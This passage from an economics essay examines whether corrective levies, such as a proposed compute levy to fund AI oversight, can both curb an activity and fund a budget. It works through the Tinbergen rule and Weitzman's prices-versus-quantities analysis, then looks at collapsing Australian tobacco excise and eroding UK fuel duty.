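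Corrective taxes can still be a good idea, because a gross cost of 33 cents per dollar may be worth bearing to prevent serious harm. But the harm has to justify the tax, so someone has to estimate how large the harm is.

### Replacing a tax or paying for something new

Throughout this debate, economists assume that a corrective tax replaces revenue from another tax. Bovenberg and de Mooij hold public spending fixed, and every reform in Goulder's survey leaves total revenue unchanged. Supporters of a compute levy who want it to fund oversight would instead spend the money on work that governments do not yet do.

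If revenue from a corrective tax pays for new spending, it cannot also cut the wage tax, and nothing offsets the effect of higher prices on real wages. Fullerton and colleagues stress that a government needs the wage tax cut to undo harm the environmental policy does in the labour market, so the cut is not a bonus. McKitrick shows that without the cut, the best charge on a harmful activity is lower and may even be zero. In one set of simulations that McKitrick cites, carbon emissions had to do more than $50 of harm per ton before a policy that raised no revenue was worth having.

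That threshold doesn't apply directly to a levy that funds an agency, because the agency's work has its own value. How to count that value depends on what would happen without the levy. If the legislature would create the agency anyway and fund it from income tax, the levy replaces another tax and the models apply. Apart from the harm it prevents, the levy then probably raises money no more cheaply than income tax does. If the agency would not otherwise exist, its work has to be worth more than the money costs society. At a μ of 1.3, an agency with a $100 million budget would have to do at least $130 million worth of good.

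Marron and Morris advise governments to consider many uses for corrective revenue, and warn that reserving it for one purpose can lock in spending that would not survive an ordinary budget process. They are also sceptical of spending it on changes the tax already encourages, such as using carbon tax revenue to subsidise wind farms. They prefer to spend it on problems the tax leaves unsolved. Testing AI models would be such a use, because a charge on computing power does not reveal what a model can do.

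## The Tinbergen rule: two targets and one tax rate

Economists in the double-dividend debate weigh harm against revenue to find the single best tax rate, but legislators more often start from definite figures, such as a ceiling on emissions or an agency's yearly budget. In the early 1950s the Dutch economist Jan Tinbergen showed that to hit several such targets at once, a government needs at least as many independent instruments as it has independent targets. This is now known as the Tinbergen rule. A levy that has to hold an activity at a chosen level and also pay for a fixed budget has two targets but only one instrument, its rate.

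### Knowns and unknowns

An economic model is a set of equations that link the government's instruments, such as tax rates, to the outcomes it cares about, such as employment. A forecaster puts in the tax rates and solves for employment. Tinbergen (1952), in *Interdependence and Consistency of Economic Policies*, reversed this by taking targets for the outcomes as given and solving for the instruments.

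Suppose a model has *N* equations, *K* targets, *L* instruments and *J* other variables that nobody has a target for. The forecaster has *K* + *J* unknowns and the policymaker has *L* + *J*. Each of them needs as many unknowns as equations:

*K* + *J* = *N* and *L* + *J* = *N*,

so *K* = *L*. If there are fewer instruments than targets, the equations generally contradict one another and no policy meets every target. If there are more, many policies do, and the government has to state its aims more exactly. (The abstract of Tinbergen's article has these two cases the other way round, apparently by a slip.)

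Equal numbers are not quite enough. Take two targets, *y*₁ and *y*₂, and two instruments, *z*₁ and *z*₂:

*y*₁ = *a* × *z*₁ + *b* × *z*₂
*y*₂ = *c* × *z*₁ + *d* × *z*₂

The government can reach any pair of targets only if *ad* − *bc* is not zero. If it is zero, both instruments move the two targets in the same proportions, so the second adds nothing. Petrol duties at the refinery and at the pump, for example, both work by raising the price to drivers, so for most purposes they count as one instrument. Acocella, Di Bartolomeo and Hughes Hallett (2011), in *The theory of economic policy*, therefore treat having as many instruments as targets as necessary but not sufficient. It is sufficient if the instruments are also linearly independent, meaning that no combination of the others can reproduce the effects of any one of them.

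### A target for the base and a target for the budget

In the worked example, where *B* = 100 − *t*, suppose the government wants a base of 40 and revenue of exactly 1,600. A base of 40 requires a rate of 60, which raises 2,400. Revenue of 1,600 requires a rate of 20 or 80. No single rate meets both targets, because choosing the base also fixes the revenue at (100 − *B*) × *B*.

Having 800 too much is a problem that most treasuries would welcome. A shortfall is harder. If the target for the base is 10, the rate has to be 90, the levy yields 900, and the other 700 must come from somewhere else. Let *G* be a payment into the agency's budget from general taxation, or a payment out of it if *G* is negative. The budget target becomes

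*t* × *B* + *G* = 1,600,

and the government now has two instruments for its two targets.

| Target for the base | Rate needed | Levy revenue | Payment *G* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 60 | 2,400 | −800 |
| 20 | 80 | 1,600 | 0 |
| 10 | 90 | 900 | 700 |

The levy hits both targets unaided in the middle row, but only because the two figures happen to fit.

A target for the tax base may come from a scientific threshold or a political bargain. *The Use of Standards and Prices for Protection of the Environment* (Baumol and Oates, 1971) recommends setting an acceptable standard as the target and using a tax to reach it, because governments can seldom measure harm well enough to set the corrective rate. *On the Superiority of Corrective Taxes to Quantity Regulation* (Kaplow and Shavell, 2002) replies that a government unsure of the harm can set the tax equal to the harm it expects. I see no way to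 also target revenue under either approach, since each already determines the tax rate.

### Which instrument for which target

Even when Tinbergen's condition establishes that a solution exists, officials who adjust one instrument at a time may not reach it. *The Appropriate Use of Monetary and Fiscal Policy* (Mundell 1962) examines this problem for a country with a fixed exchange rate that wants both full employment without inflation and a balance between the money flowing in and out of the country. The country's instruments are the interest rate and the government's budget surplus. Raising either one reduces spending, and therefore imports, but a higher interest rate also attracts foreign capital, so the interest rate has relatively more influence on the balance of payments.

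Suppose that raising the budget surplus or the interest rate by one unit reduces domestic demand equally, but raising the interest rate improves the balance of payments twice as much. The country has full employment and a payments deficit of 10. If the government raises its budget surplus to close the deficit, it causes unemployment. The central bank then cuts the interest rate to restore employment, capital leaves, and the deficit returns at 20. Another round takes it to 40. If the roles are reversed, the central bank raises the interest rate to close the deficit, the government loosens its budget to restore employment, and the deficit returns at only 5. Mundell's rule is therefore to pair each policy with the objective on which it has the most influence relative to the other policy.

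The levy's rate affects both the harmful activity and the agency's budget, while the payment from general taxation affects only the budget. The rate should therefore be set to meet the target for the activity, and the payment should cover any remaining gap in the budget. Officials who use the rate to balance the budget can widen the shortfall or increase the harmful activity. At a rate of 90, the levy raises 900, which is 700 less than the agency needs. If officials raise the rate to 95 because they believe a higher rate will bring in more money, revenue falls to 475. If they realize that a lower rate would raise more and cut it to 80, revenue reaches the required 1,600, but the harmful activity doubles from 10 to 20.

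### Minimums, maximums and near misses

Most people who want less of a harmful activity would accept a larger reduction than their target, and most agencies would accept a surplus. If the targets are a base of at most 40 and revenue of at least 1,600, any rate from 60 to 80 meets both. This is consistent with the Tinbergen rule, which concerns exact targets. A single rate fails only when the ranges of rates that meet each target do not overlap. For example, a base of at most 10 requires a rate of at least 90, but revenue of at least 1,600 requires a rate between 20 and 80.

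For a budget of *F*, the lowest ceiling on the base that a single rate can respect is

50 − √(2,500 − *F*).

With a budget of 900 the ceiling must be at least 10, with 1,600 it must be at least 20, and with 2,500 it has to be 50. If the levy is the agency's only source of money, the government must tolerate more of the activity when the agency costs more.

The overlap can also disappear later. Suppose demand falls for unrelated reasons, so that *B* = 80 − *t*. A rate of 60, which used to meet both targets, now raises only 1,200. Only a rate of 40 still meets both, with no margin. A legislature that relies on overlapping ranges should check whether they would still overlap in a much smaller market.

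When the ranges do not overlap, a government can still miss both targets by a little. Acocella and colleagues credit this approach to the economist Henri Theil, who had the policymaker minimise a loss that grows with the distance from each target. A best policy then exists even when there are too few instruments. Take a target of 10 for the base and 1,600 for revenue, and suppose the government minds ten extra units of the activity as much as a shortfall of 700. One possible loss is

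((*B* − 10) ÷ 10)² + ((1,600 − *R*) ÷ 700)².

At a rate of 80 or 90 the loss is 1, because each of these rates meets one target and misses the other by the full amount. The loss is smallest, at about 0.47, near a rate of 85, where the base is 15 and revenue is 1,275. If the government gave the budget term four times the weight, the best rate would be about 82.

The rule that divides the harm by the marginal cost of public funds is similar, since it also arrives at one rate by assigning a value to revenue. The weak point is the loss function, which squares the shortfall and so treats a small one as nearly harmless. That may be true for a road programme that can resurface fewer miles, but it is less plausible for a laboratory that cannot open without all its equipment.

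Tinbergen's count is a minimum, and a cautious government may want more instruments than targets. Brainard (1967), in *Uncertainty and the effectiveness of policy*, found that when policymakers are unsure how strongly their instruments work, they should in general use all of them, even for one target. Suppose a government wants to cut an activity by 40 units and can use a tax and a subsidy for substitutes. Each is expected to cut one unit for every unit of effort, with a standard deviation of half a unit, and their errors are unrelated. If the government relies on one instrument, the standard deviation of the total cut is 20 units. If it splits the effort equally between them, the standard deviation falls to about 14, much as spreading money across investments reduces risk.

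### A tax or a limit

The main alternative to taxing an activity is to limit it. A government can require a permit for each unit and auction only 40 permits. In the worked example, bidders push the price of a permit up to 60 and the auction raises 2,400, the same as a tax of 60 would.

When demand is known, an auctioned limit does not supply the missing second instrument, because it is not independent of the tax. Users will pay 60 in all for the fortieth unit, so if the government keeps the limit at 40 and adds a tax of 20 a unit, bidders pay only 40 for a permit and total revenue is still 2,400. Giving the permits away does create a separate choice. With 40 free permits and a tax of 40 a unit, the base is 40, revenue is 1,600 as required, and the permit holders keep the other 800. But no combination of free permits and a tax can raise more than 900 from a base of 10, so this approach helps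 only a government that would otherwise collect too much.

Taxes and limits differ when the government has to act before it knows how hard people will find it to cut back. Weitzman (1974), in *Prices vs. Quantities*, derived a formula for which is better. Let *k* be how fast the cost of cutting one more unit rises as people cut more, *s* how fast the harm from one more unit rises with the level of the activity, and σ² the variance of the government's error about the cost. The expected advantage of a tax over a limit is approximately

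Δ = σ² × (*k* − *s*) ÷ (2 × *k*²).

The tax is better if *k* exceeds *s*, and the limit is better if *s* exceeds *k*.

Suppose demand is equally likely to be 120 − *t* or 80 − *t*, and the government must choose between a tax of 60 and an auctioned limit of 40 before it knows which. In the flat case, every unit does 60 of harm. In the steep case, harm per unit is 60 at a base of 40 and rises by 3 with each further unit. The table shows the loss to society compared with the best possible base.

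| | Tax of 60 | Limit of 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Base, high or low demand | 60 or 20 | 40 |
| Price per unit, high or low demand | 60 | 80 or 40 |
| Revenue, high or low demand | 3,600 or 1,200 | 3,200 or 1,600 |
| Loss if harm is flat | 0 | 200 |
| Loss if harm is steep | 450 | 50 |

With σ² = 400 and *k* = 1, the formula gives the tax an advantage of 200 in the flat case (*s* = 0) and the limit an advantage of 400 in the steep case (*s* = 3), which matches the table.

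A limit is valuable when exceeding it would be very harmful. Weitzman's example is the amount of pollution that just makes a river unfit for swimming. Uncertainty about the harm does not favour either a limit or a tax, because it affects both equally, unless the harm and the cost of cutting back tend to be high at the same time. People who argue for a limit because the harm is uncertain therefore also need to show that the harm rises steeply. For carbon dioxide it does not, at least over a few years. Weitzman (2018), in *Prices or Quantities Dominate Banking and Borrowing*, explains that the damage comes from the total stock in the atmosphere, to which a few years' emissions add very little, so economists who model the stock strongly favour taxes.

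Kaplow and Shavell object that the formula compares a limit with an unnecessarily crude tax. A government could publish a schedule in which the tax rate rises with the harm, as income tax rates rise with income. In the steep case, such a schedule would lead to a base of 45 or 35, the best outcome for each level of demand. A limit is itself a schedule, with a rate of zero up to the permitted quantity and a prohibitive rate beyond it. Weitzman compared only a single rate with a single quantity because both are simple and governments use them. The objection seems decisive for a single polluter. It is weaker where harm depends on all firms' combined total, because no firm then knows its rate until the others have acted, although Kaplow and Shavell think taxes keep most of their advantage even then.

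Weitzman's formula leaves out revenue, which matters to an agency with a fixed budget. Both instruments in the table raise 2,400 on average, but an agency that needs 1,600 would fall short half the time under the tax and never under the limit. If users become willing to pay 1 less for every unit, tax revenue falls by 60 because they buy one fewer unit at a rate of 60. Revenue from auctioning the limit's 40 permits falls by only 40, because each permit sells for 1 less. Auction revenue is steadier when the tax rate is above the revenue peak, and tax revenue is steadier when the rate is below it. For small changes in what users will pay, this holds for a demand curve of any shape.

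Governments can also combine a tax with a quantity limit. Weitzman points out in the 2018 paper, crediting Roberts and Spence, that a tax with a floor and a ceiling on the quantity must do better than a pure tax or a pure limit, because each of those is a special case of it. The combination handles uncertainty better, but it does not increase the maximum revenue that a small tax base can yield.

### Counting targets in environmental policy

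Economists have used the Tinbergen rule to argue both for and against additional environmental policies. *Rationales for additional climate policy instruments under a carbon price* sets out the textbook case against them, that one externality needs one corrective tax and further instruments are at best redundant and may do damage. Subsidies for renewable energy on top of a carbon price are the usual example. But a government that also wants to develop new energy industries has two targets, so the rule supports a second policy. The rule cannot settle the underlying dispute over whether new industries are an aim in themselves or only a way to cut emissions.

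An agency's budget raises the same question. If inspection and lower activity both reduce the same harm, the government has one ultimate target and two instruments. It should then compare what another 100 spent on inspection would prevent with what a higher levy would prevent, and it has no reason to treat either figure as fixed. I think this is the most serious objection to applying the rule here, though it does little to help an agency whose payroll is already set for the year.

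Some governments have a further target, redistribution. Lawton (2024), in *The function(s) of taxation*, counts it among the core functions of tax, alongside raising revenue and regulating behaviour, and observes that regulatory taxes almost always fall hardest on those least able to pay. Other taxes and public spending can offset this, so one regressive levy need not make the whole system regressive. Lawton also worries that a tax people are meant to avoid may teach them that avoiding tax is acceptable, but says this needs more research. If that is right, a corrective levy could weaken the other taxes that are supposed to make up its shortfall.

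The economist Robert Lucas made a more general criticism in 1976. Tinbergen's equations assume that people respond to an instrument in the same way whatever policy lies behind it, but people who understand the policy will plan around it. Suppose a law automatically raises the levy whenever revenue falls below the agency's budget. A large firm that pays much of the levy would foresee that cutting its activity will raise the rate on what remains, so it might cut less than past data suggest. Acocella and colleagues accept this criticism of the original theory but deny that governments lose control altogether, since private firms can rarely cancel out a policy completely and would not usually want to. A government can allow for firms' reactions, but it has to estimate how they respond to the rule for changing the rate as well as to the rate itself.

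## Tobacco taxes: decades of rising revenue, then decline

Australia's forecasts of tobacco tax revenue have failed badly, although tobacco duty ought to be one of the easier corrective taxes to forecast because economists have published hundreds of estimates of how smokers respond to price. The share of Australians aged 14 and over who smoke every day fell from 19.5 per cent in 2001 (The Medical Republic, *Smoking hits record low*) to 11.0 per cent in 2019 (Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, *National Drug Strategy Household Survey*). Yet tobacco tax receipts did not peak until 2019–20, at A$16.3 billion. The government expected only A$4.1 billion for 2025–26, although the tax on each cigarette had kept rising.

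### Why fewer smokers paid more tax

Revenue could grow while smoking declined because most smokers paid the higher price. The usual elasticity of 0.4 for rich countries comes from meta-analyses, which pool many studies. Hoffer gives the usual figure for poorer countries as 0.8.

Smoking also falls for reasons unrelated to price, so the rate has to keep rising for revenue to stand still. Let *d* be the percentage by which taxed sales would fall each year at an unchanged real price, *s* the share of tax in the price, and ε the elasticity. Real revenue holds steady if the real tax rate rises each year by about *g* per cent, where

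*g* × (1 − ε × *s*) = *d*.

The table shows the annual increase needed when tax is 77 per cent of the price, roughly the Australian share in 2026–27.

| Elasticity | Sales otherwise falling 2% a year | Sales otherwise falling 5% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 2.9% | 7.2% |
| 0.9 | 6.5% | 16% |
| 1.3 | No increase is enough | No increase is enough |

With the usual elasticity and a slow decline in smoking, a government can maintain its tobacco revenue for decades by raising the tax. This gets harder if smokers become more responsive to price or smoking declines faster, and both may well happen at once when a new substitute such as vaping arrives.

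Elasticity estimates depend on which responses a study counts. Australia's Parliamentary Budget Office (2026), which estimates the cost of policies for members of parliament, puts traditional estimates between 0.2 and 0.7. Studies that account for smokers switching products or sellers have found elasticities as high as 1.477. The office uses 0.9 for tobacco, adapted from American estimates from 2018. Frontier Economics' figure of 2.61 for recent British data is higher than any of these.

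Taxed sales can respond much more to a price rise when smokers switch to illegal sellers. The office assumes a cross-price elasticity of 1 between legal and illegal tobacco, which on the usual definition means that a 1 per cent rise in the legal price increases illegal sales by 1 per cent. If illegal sales are a tenth the size of legal ones, that switching reduces legal sales by about 0.1 per cent. If they are three times the size, as the office assumes for 2025–26, it reduces legal sales by about 3 per cent. This is a rough reading of the office's model, which also takes account of the absolute gap in price, but it suggests how a tax can be well below the revenue-maximising rate while the illegal market is small, and far above it once that market has grown.

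### Australia's vanishing receipts

Australia charges a fixed excise on each cigarette and raises it every March and September in line with average earnings. From September 2023 the government added an extra increase of 5 per cent a year for three years. The University of Sydney's *Tobacco excise revenue has tanked amid a booming black market* (2025) puts the excise at about A$1.40 a cigarette in April 2025, before general sales tax. The rate rose by 112 per cent between 2017 and 2025, according to Michael West Media's *New data lights up enormity of tobacco black market*.

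Receipts fell from the 2019–20 peak to A$12.6 billion in 2022–23 and A$9.7 billion in 2023–24. The table gives later official forecasts in billions of Australian dollars. The first two rows come from *Statement 4*, the revenue chapter of the Australian Government's March 2025 budget, and the third from the government's *Mid-Year Economic and Fiscal Outlook 2025–26*.

| Forecast made in | 2024–25 | 2025–26 | 2026–27 | 2027–28 | 2028–29 |
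|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | 8.75 | 8.65 | – | – | – |
| March 2025 | 7.40 | 7.05 | 6.80 | 6.75 | 6.70 |
| December 2025 | 7.77 (actual) | 5.45 | 4.80 | 4.55 | 4.35 |
| May 2026 | – | 4.1 | 3.6 | – | – |

The government cut its forecasts of tobacco tax revenue by A$6.9 billion over five years in March 2025 and by A$8.2 billion over four years that December. In May 2026 it cut them by another A$8 billion over the five years to 2029–30, according to Shteyman's news agency report *Up in smoke*. Receipts should be just over A$2 billion a year by 2030, according to an Australian Financial Review report reposted by Shrewd Economist as *Violent Tobacco Black Market Wipes $6b from Federal Budget* (2026).

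In each forecast, officials accounted for the losses so far but assumed that the largest falls were over. In March 2025, they expected receipts to fall by 5 per cent in 2025–26 and to be almost flat by 2028. By May 2026, they expected a fall of 47 per cent in 2025–26 alone. According to the Parliamentary Budget Office's *2026–27 Medium Term Budget Outlook* (2026), the 2023–24 budget forecast A$14.7 billion for 2026–27, but three budgets later the forecast for that year was A$3.6 billion. A public body that had planned its spending around a fixed share of the first forecast would now expect about a quarter of that money. The office projects that tobacco excise will halve again as a share of the economy by 2036–37.

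### Quitting or buying elsewhere

The December 2025 budget update attributed its downgrade to a "persistent and significant decline in legal tobacco consumption". This decline could mean that people had stopped smoking or that they had stopped paying the tax. The budget office blames a large shift to illegal tobacco, which high excise encouraged.

The University of Sydney's *New data shows just 5.6 percent of Australians now smoke daily* (2026) reports that 5.6 per cent of people aged 14 and over said they smoked daily in the 2025 household survey, down by a third from 8.3 per cent in 2022–23. Tobacco tax receipts were on course to fall by nearly 60 per cent between 2023–24 and 2025–26, even though the tax rate was rising, so quitting cannot explain all of the lost revenue.

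In June 2026 the Australian Bureau of Statistics published experimental estimates of nicotine consumption based on traces in wastewater. The share from illegal products rose from 12 per cent in 2017 to 80 per cent in 2025. Total consumption rose by almost 40 per cent while the population grew by 14 per cent, so consumption per person rose by more than a fifth.

These figures cover vapes, pouches and nicotine gum as well as tobacco, and this kind of wastewater testing cannot tell one source from another. Nicotine consumption can rise while smoking falls if enough people vape. Cancer Council Australia's *New ABS estimates on illicit nicotine show urgent enforcement crackdown* (2026) says the samples date from August to October 2024. If so, the figures for late 2025 must depend partly on modelling.

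The bureau's separate figures for tobacco are harder to reconcile with the survey. According to the Bunbury Herald's *Australia nicotine consumption skyrockets 40 per cent since 2017*, legal tobacco fell from 3,345 kilograms in the March quarter of 2022 to 1,241 in the December quarter of 2025, while illegal tobacco rose from 1,707 to 5,143. (These must be weights of nicotine, since the legal cigarettes for a single quarter weigh hundreds of tonnes.) The total therefore rose by about 26 per cent, while the survey recorded a steep fall in smoking over the same period.

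Another wastewater study, by Wang and colleagues, estimated that illegal tobacco's share rose from about 9 per cent in 2017 to 33 per cent in 2023. The bureau's figures imply a similar share, 34 per cent, for early 2022, so the dispute is mainly about what has happened since.

Tax receipts offer a check on the later figures. At a tax of about A$1.50 a cigarette, receipts of A$4.1 billion imply about 2.7 billion taxed cigarettes. The Parliamentary Budget Office assumes a typical smoker smokes 13 cigarettes a day, or 4,745 a year. The table shows how many such smokers there would be if a given share of cigarettes were untaxed.

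| Untaxed share of cigarettes | Smokers required | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|
| 56% | 1.3 million | Daily smokers in the 2025 survey |
| 75% | 2.3 million | Share the budget office assumes for tobacco |
| 80% | 2.9 million | Share in the statistics bureau's estimates |

Even if the survey is right about the number of smokers, more than half of all cigarettes escape the tax. The true share is probably higher, because the same method underestimates how many cigarettes were smoked in earlier years. About 2.3 million people smoked in 2019, and at 13 cigarettes a day they would have smoked 10.9 billion that year. But the A$16.3 billion collected in 2019–20 equals the tax on 11.6 billion cigarettes at the 2025 rate, and on even more at the lower rate then in force. Either people smoked more heavily then or surveys miss a good deal of smoking.

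Smokers also seem to underreport illegal purchases. In 2025, 34 per cent said they had recently used illegal tobacco, up from 16.7 per cent in 2022–23, according to Scimex's *Daily smoking rates have fallen over the past 20 years*. If these smokers had bought only illegal tobacco and smoked an average amount, it would make up 34 per cent of the market, too little to explain the tax receipts. Some smokers may not know they are buying it. Of those who reported buying branded illegal tobacco, 57 per cent got it from a tobacconist.

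Shteyman reports that illegal sales are costing the budget A$12 billion compared with 2019. But that is the entire fall in receipts, which would mean that none of it came from people giving up smoking. Excise on the untaxed cigarettes would have been about A$5 billion using the survey's count of smokers, or about A$12 billion using the budget office's 75 per cent share. The treasury would recover less than either sum if the illegal trade disappeared, because people who smoke 13 cigarettes a day at 70 cents each would not all smoke as many at more than three times the price.

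### Cutting the tax or policing the trade

Retailers, tobacco companies and some economists want the government to cut the excise. The most detailed modelling on their side is in Oxford Economics Australia's *Reset excise and strengthen enforcement to cut illicit tobacco* (2026). Ritchies IGA, a supermarket chain that sells tobacco, paid for it. The consultants asked 1,500 regular smokers to choose between products at different prices and combined their answers with sales data from retailers and a major manufacturer. They estimated that returning the excise to its 2019 level and strengthening enforcement would cut the illegal share of the market from 64 to 37 per cent by 2029 and raise an extra A$3.1 billion.

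That gain depends heavily on how much revenue the tax would raise without the cut. A Ritchies release on Medianet gives modelled revenue of A$4.65 billion in 2028–29 after the cut. Oxford Economics expects only A$1.5 billion without it, which makes the gain that year about A$3.1 billion. Against the government's December 2025 forecast of A$4.35 billion for the same year, the gain would be A$0.3 billion. Later downgrades make Oxford Economics' lower forecast look more reasonable, but even on its figures the government would recover little of the A$16.3 billion it once collected. Oxford Economics also modelled the tax cut together with enforcement, so the headline result does not show what the cut would do alone.

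The Parliamentary Budget Office makes assumptions that are much less favourable to a tax cut. It puts the average legal cigarette at A$2.29, of which A$1.76 is tax, and the average illegal one at A$0.69. It also assumes that smokers rarely switch to a product that costs over 50 per cent more than the one they use. On that assumption, the legal price would have to fall to about A$1.04, and the tax to about A$0.51, before the typical buyer of illegal cigarettes considered returning. Legal sales would then need to grow to about three and a half times their current level to keep revenue the same. Because three-quarters of tobacco is now illegal, legal sellers would have to win back more than four-fifths of the untaxed market, unless cheaper cigarettes led people to smoke more.

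A return to the 2019 rate would fall well short of this. Since the excise rose by 112 per cent between 2017 and 2025, the 2017 rate must have been about 70 cents. Even that rate, with sales tax, would leave legal cigarettes at about A$1.35, nearly twice the illegal price, and the 2019 rate was higher. The office also expects manufacturers to keep part of any small cut as profit. If the office is right, a modest cut would lose revenue on the legal cigarettes people already buy and win back few customers. But the 50 per cent rule is a modelling assumption. Some smokers would pay more than that to avoid an illegal seller, and some legal brands cost less than the average. Oxford Economics at least asked smokers what they would do, although people do not always do what they say in surveys.

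Lachlan Vass, a researcher at the economics institute e61, argues that the government would need to combine enforcement with a cut in the excise, at least back to the 2019 rate. Vass says enforcement alone cannot overcome the incentive of A$30 a pack that the excise gives criminals, and that a cut alone would probably fail now that the distribution networks exist.

Health researchers oppose any cut. The NHMRC Centre of Research Excellence on Achieving the Tobacco Endgame set out their case in *Supplementary Questions*, its written answers to a New South Wales parliamentary inquiry. (The centre is funded mainly by public research grants.) Smugglers have already paid to build their networks and could still profit at lower prices, so a lower excise might make both legal and illegal tobacco cheaper. Brazil cut its tax to discourage smuggling, but manufacturers raised their own prices and the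 illegal trade continued. After Brazil raised the tax again in 2011, revenue rose and smoking fell.

The centre also cites a 2025 study of Brazilian smokers that found no significant switching to illegal cigarettes when legal prices rose. This is weaker evidence for Australia, because the study's researchers suggest that the legal price in Brazil was already twice the illegal one, so most people willing to switch may have done so before. Australia's illegal share was small in 2017 and grew enormously while the excise more than doubled. Other things changed too, including the supply of illegal vapes, but the widening price gap very likely had some effect. The researchers argue more convincingly that smokers who left the legal market because of the price gap may not return when it narrows.

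The government sides with the health researchers on policy. Its treasurer, Jim Chalmers, rejects a tax cut that British American Tobacco and others have proposed. Shteyman reports in *Budget takes $8.2b hit thanks to black market tobacco* that the government put about A$350 million into enforcement over two budgets. Receipts kept falling, but that does not prove enforcement is useless, since the money is small compared with the tax that smokers evade and some of the new powers are recent. Some of the best evidence for enforcement comes from Oxford Economics. When the authorities closed illegal shops, a major retailer's tobacco sales went from 55 per cent below the previous year's level to 34 per cent below it within six weeks. The retailer's sales therefore rose by almost half, though from a very low level, and the consultants warn that the effect may fade.

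Enforcement has a limited yield as well. If the 1.3 million daily smokers in the survey paid the full excise on 13 cigarettes a day, the government would collect about A$9 billion, but many would smoke less or quit at that price, which would reduce the sum. If it works, enforcement is still better than a tax cut for a government that wants both less smoking and more revenue, because it raises the price for people who smoke untaxed cigarettes, while a tax cut can recover revenue only by making legal cigarettes cheaper.

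### Britain, Ireland and the United States

British receipts have declined more slowly and for different reasons. The OBR, the country's official budget forecaster, estimates in *Tobacco duties* (2025) that the duties will raise £8 billion in 2025–26. Receipts fell in cash terms after 2011–12, even though the fixed duty on a pack of 20 rose from £3.10 in 2011 to £7.07 by November 2025, so taxed consumption must have fallen by more than half. For most of this period, the law raised the duty by 2 per cent a year above inflation, which would be too little to hold real revenue steady in any row of the earlier table.

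The OBR attributes the weakness to a faster decline in smoking, the spread of vaping and a shift to heated tobacco, which is taxed less. It does not list growth in illegal sales among its reasons. Since November 2022 it has cut its forecast of receipts for 2027–28 by £2.7 billion, partly to correct a mistake about the pandemic. Receipts rose when travel restrictions kept smokers from buying cheaper cigarettes abroad. Forecasters assumed the increase was permanent, but it disappeared when travel resumed. Receipts can therefore rise or fall without a matching change in smoking.

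Taxed sales can fall further where duties are higher still. Hoffer notes that Ireland, which has the highest cigarette tax in the European Union, raised its rates by more than 300 per cent over 25 years but collected less in 2024 than in 2000, even in nominal terms. The number of taxed packs must therefore have fallen by more than three-quarters. Many smokers may have quit, but the fall also includes packs that smokers bought abroad or from smugglers.

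In the United States, by contrast, Congress raised the federal cigarette tax to about $1.01 a pack in 2009 and then left it there for more than a decade, so federal cigarette receipts moved in step with the number of taxed packs. A smoker who drives to a neighbouring state with a lower tax still pays the federal one, which makes the federal figures a better guide to smoking than those of any single state. They reveal little about why smoking changed, but demand studies help a little. The American estimates that Australia's budget office adapted suggest that a 10 per cent rise in cigarette prices increases vape use by only about 1.5 per cent. If that is right, cigarette taxes account for little of the growth in vaping, and much of the switch from cigarettes would have happened without them.

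## Fuel duties: electric cars and the search for a replacement

A driver who switches to an electric car stops paying fuel duty but can still drive as far as before. Britain's fuel duty, a fixed charge on each litre of petrol and diesel, raised roughly 2.2 per cent of GDP at its peak in 1998–99 and about 0.8 per cent in 2025–26. The OBR's *Economic and fiscal outlook* (2025) projects that it will raise 0.1 per cent by 2050–51. Electric cars explain most of the projected fall but very little of the fall since 1998–99, about half of which happened because governments let inflation reduce the real value of the rate.

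### What has reduced fuel duty so far

The method behind the official forecasts helps to separate the causes. According to the OBR's *Fuel duties*, forecasters estimate how far vehicles will travel, remove the distance that electric vehicles cover, and convert the rest into litres with an assumption about fuel efficiency. Revenue is then

*R* = *t* × *M* × (1 − *s*) × *f*,

where *t* is the duty per litre, *M* the total distance, *s* the share of it driven on electricity, and *f* the litres that a petrol or diesel vehicle burns per mile. The government sets *t*, and the other three terms make up the tax base.

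Duty rose from about 45p a litre in 1998–99 to 53p in 2025–26, while prices roughly doubled. The economy grew by a little over half in real terms and road traffic by a little under a fifth. Dividing receipts by the rate gives about 48 billion litres in the first year and 46 billion in the last, so drivers still buy nearly as much taxed fuel as in 1998–99. By 2025 about one car in twenty was fully electric. Cars account for some 60 per cent of fuel duty, so electric cars had displaced perhaps 3 per cent of the fuel. The table gives a rough estimate, based on these figures, of each cause's share. The shares are calculated using logarithms because the effects of the causes multiply.

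| Cause | Change, 1998–99 to 2025–26 | Share of the fall relative to GDP |
|---|---|---|
| Duty per litre, after inflation | −41% | about 50% |
| Miles driven per unit of economic output | −25% | about 30% |
| Fuel per mile in petrol and diesel vehicles | −15% | about 15% |
| Electric cars | −3% | about 3% |

Only the last two rows, less than a fifth of the total, reflect erosion of the tax base by cars that burn less taxed fuel. The first row is a policy choice, and the second arises because traffic grew more slowly than the economy.

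In 2011 the duty was worth about as much after inflation as it had been in 1998–99, so nearly all the loss in its real value came after 2011. Governments have postponed planned increases for 16 years in a row, and in March 2022 the government also temporarily cut the rate by 5p. In the November 2025 budget, the government promised to restore the 5p in three steps from September 2026. In May 2026 ministers put that off until January 2027, and in October they put it off again until July 2027. Carbon Brief's *UK budget 2026* (2026) describes the October budget as an attempt to hold down energy costs during a global crisis. That helps explain the latest delay, but earlier chancellors also froze the duty in calmer years.

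The OBR estimates that the freezes and the 5p cut cost £120 billion between 2010–11 and 2026–27, compared with raising the duty in line with inflation. That is about five years of receipts at the current level. The estimate already accounts for the fuel that drivers would not have bought at a higher price.

The main rate of fuel duty has stayed at 52.95p since 2022. Receipts were £25.1 billion in 2022–23, according to the OBR, and about £24.6 billion in 2025–26, so with the rate unchanged, the amount of fuel taxed fell by only about 2 per cent. Over the same period, receipts fell from 1.0 to 0.8 per cent of GDP, a drop of about a fifth. Using that drop to measure the switch to electric cars would exaggerate the switch many times over.

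The causes overlap, because the freeze has probably slowed the switch to efficient and electric cars and so kept the tax base larger. This effect may be bigger than the usual long-run elasticities imply, because in research cited by the OECD, drivers responded much more to a change in fuel tax than to an equal change in the pre-tax price.

### When electric cars take over

The OBR's *Economic and fiscal outlook* (2026) forecasts that fuel duty will raise £24 billion in 2026–27 and peak at £27 billion in 2028–29. By 2031–32 it forecasts receipts about £2.1 billion below the peak, as the growing number of electric vehicles outweighs the planned rises in the rate. A higher duty would probably still raise more money in 2031–32, so the fall in receipts does not mean that the rate has passed its revenue-maximising level. The tax base shrinks every year whatever the rate.

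The rise in receipts to £27 billion depends on ministers raising the duty rate as promised. If the rate stays where it is, receipts will be about £4 billion a year lower on average between 2027–28 and 2031–32, and may already have peaked in recent years.

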